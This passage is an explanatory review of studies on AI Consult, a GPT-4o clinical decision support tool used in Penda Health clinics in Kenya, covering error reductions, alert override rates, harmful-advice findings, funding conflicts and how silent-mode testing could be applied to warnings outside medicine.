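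*AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness and colleagues, 2025) describes AI Consult, a tool that runs in the medical records system of Penda Health, a network of primary-care clinics. Each time a clinician finishes a part of the record, such as the diagnosis or the prescriptions, GPT-4o reads the notes so far and returns a colour, a reason and a suggested action. Green means no concern. Yellow shows a bell that the clinician can ignore. Red opens a window that the clinician has to acknowledge but can close without changing anything. The colour is GPT-4o's own judgement, guided by written examples of each level, not a calculated gap between probabilities.

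Penda gave the tool to about half its clinicians from January to April 2025, effectively at random within each clinic. In the other clinicians' visits, the tool stored its colours without showing them. The study covered 106 clinicians and almost 40,000 visits, and 108 physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which ones had used the tool.

During the main period, clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors (95% interval 7% to 24%) and 13% fewer treatment errors (7% to 18%). The figures imply that treatment errors, by the reviewers' standard, fell from about 57% of visits to about 49%.

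Warnings were far more frequent than in PRAIM. At the start, about 45% of visits with the tool had a red response on the first check of at least one part of the record. Because errors were also far more frequent, many of these warnings could still be justified. The colours did carry information about errors in diagnosis and treatment, but not about errors in choosing tests:

| Final colour | Diagnostic errors | Treatment errors | Errors in choosing tests |
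|---|---|---|---|
| Red | 46% | 68% | 29% |
| Yellow | 35% | 54% | 33% |
| Green | 21% | 34% | 31% |

A third of the treatments with a green light had an error, so a clinician who read green as "correct" would often be misled. The reviewers' ratings are also noisy, since two physicians who rated the same visit agreed only modestly on whether it contained an error.

The reviewers judged written notes, and the tool encouraged clinicians to write longer ones, so part of the improvement may be in the notes rather than the care. The median visit took 16.4 minutes with the tool and 13.0 without it. Patients' reports didn't clearly show a benefit, since 3.8% with the tool and 4.3% without it said they weren't feeling better, and that difference could be due to chance. OpenAI, which makes GPT-4o, paid for the study and selected the reviewers. All but one of the 18 co-authors work for OpenAI or Penda.

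### The randomised trial of 2026

*Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026) describes a later trial with more independent funding. The researchers randomly assigned 103 clinical officers at 16 Penda clinics to work with or without AI Consult. They counted treatment failures within 14 days, such as a return visit with the same symptoms, an unplanned hospital visit or a missed diagnosis.

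Treatment failed for 102 of 4,693 patients (2.2%) with the tool and 94 of 4,654 (2.0%) without. After adjustment for differences between clinicians and clinics, the odds ratio was 0.77 in the tool's favour, but the 95% interval of 0.55 to 1.08 includes 1 (no effect). The trial could reliably detect only a halving of failures, from 2% to 1%. The result is compatible with anything from 13 fewer failures per 1,000 patients with the tool to one more.

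Reviewers of the notes were more likely to find the diagnosis and the treatment plan appropriate when clinicians had the tool. Most patients in primary care recover anyway, so better-rated decisions may prevent too few failures for a trial of this size to detect. The comparison may also understate the tool's effect, because the trial began four days after the 2025 study ended, in the same network, and some of the clinicians without the tool may already have learned from it.

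A panel of six Kenyan family physicians reviewed 1,000 red alerts from the trial. They rated the advice as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate in 92% of cases and as unsafe or inappropriate to some degree in 4%. Clinicians followed the advice fully in 19.5% of cases, partly in 57.3% and not at all in 23.2%. The panel considered the clinician's response justified in only 28.4%. Two of the three co-authors from Penda hold stock options in the company, and OpenAI supplied computing credits, but the Gates Foundation paid for the study and OpenAI had no part in the analysis.

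### Why people override warnings, and what lowers the rate

People may reject warnings even when they are rare. In PRAIM, an alert appeared on fewer than 1% of scans, and radiologists rejected 52% of the alerts. Penda's main measure was the share of visits "left in red", where the last check of at least one part of the record was still red. In the first weeks of the 2025 study, this share was 35% to 40% whether or not clinicians could see the colours, so the warnings had little effect in that period.

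Korom and colleagues point out that a clinician may leave a warning unresolved because it never appeared, because the clinician didn't read it, or because the clinician disagreed. Penda found problems of all three kinds and changed the tool and its use:

- Penda had first planned to run the check when the patient left for the laboratory or pharmacy. By then the clinician had often explained the plan and found it awkward to retract, so Penda moved the check to the moment the clinician finished a field.
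- Acknowledging one red alert could trigger a check of half-written notes and produce another. Engineers removed this loop.
- Early versions gave too many red alerts for gaps in the patient's history. Penda relaxed that threshold and kept red for problems such as missing vital signs.
- Responses slowed down when many clinicians used the tool at once. Penda reduced the average wait to under three seconds.
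- Colleagues coached clinicians, and managers showed them how their share of visits left in red compared with others'.

The share then fell to 20% among clinicians with the tool and stayed at 40% among the rest. The reduction in treatment errors was 4% before the coaching period, too small to distinguish from chance, and 13% during it. Because Penda changed several things at about the same time, the study can't show which mattered most. Coaching also didn't work for everyone. The tenth of clinicians who left the fewest visits in red got down to almost none, while the worst tenth slipped back towards the end.

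Some overrides reflect knowledge that the tool lacks. One clinician complained of red alerts for prescribing injections even when the notes recorded that the patient was vomiting and couldn't keep medicine down. In an interview for *Mixed-methods evaluation of clinician experiences and adoption patterns* (Obong'o and colleagues, 2026), a clinician said the tool sometimes recommended drugs that are unavailable in Kenya.

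A low override rate is therefore a poor target by itself, because people can reach it by accepting bad advice. In *Safety of a large language model-based clinical decision support system* (Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues, 2026), physicians reviewed 1,469 visits from July to September 2024, when clinicians at Penda got the tool's feedback only if they requested it. Clinicians left their notes unchanged in 62% of visits. The tool gave harmful advice in 115 visits, and that advice ended up in the final notes in 67 of them. It fully removed a risk from the clinician's original notes in 118 visits.

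An internal Penda audit of 99 outputs from the on-request version had found none that were harmful. If the true rate were 7.8%, as in the larger review, the chance of finding none would be about 1 in 3,000, so the two groups of reviewers probably applied different standards. A company that measures how often people obey its warnings should also have someone independent check whether the warnings were right.

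The right threshold can also change after launch. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* (2026) tested Google's mammography system on past scans and then ran it at 12 British sites without letting it affect care. The new scans differed enough from the old ones that the threshold needed recalibration. If the system had been issuing warnings, radiologists might have received too many or too few.

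### Outside medicine

Comparable field evidence outside medicine is scarce. In the experiments with trivia teams and visual puzzles, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's, but they saw the AI's answer every time, not only when it strongly disagreed. Those experiments can show how people respond to a conflicting answer, but not how they respond after a month of frequent false alarms. In invoice approval, legal review, hiring and content moderation, no published trial appears to have measured both how often such warnings fired and whether final decisions improved.

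The medical results don't transfer directly to these settings. A radiologist can look again at a marked region in a minute or two, and a biopsy can later show whether the warning was right. An invoice clerk who gets a warning about a supplier may have to make phone calls, and the company may never learn whether holding the invoice was necessary.

A company can still copy Penda's silent mode before it shows anyone a warning. The program scores the clerks' choices in the background for a few weeks, and an experienced reviewer checks the cases that would have triggered a warning and a random sample of the rest. The reviewer should judge each case before learning what the program or the clerk chose. The company can then calculate what share of the warnings were justified and estimate how many errors they would miss, at several possible cut-offs. This can't show how clerks would react to the warnings,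 so the company then needs to show them to a random half of the clerks and compare the two groups' final decisions.
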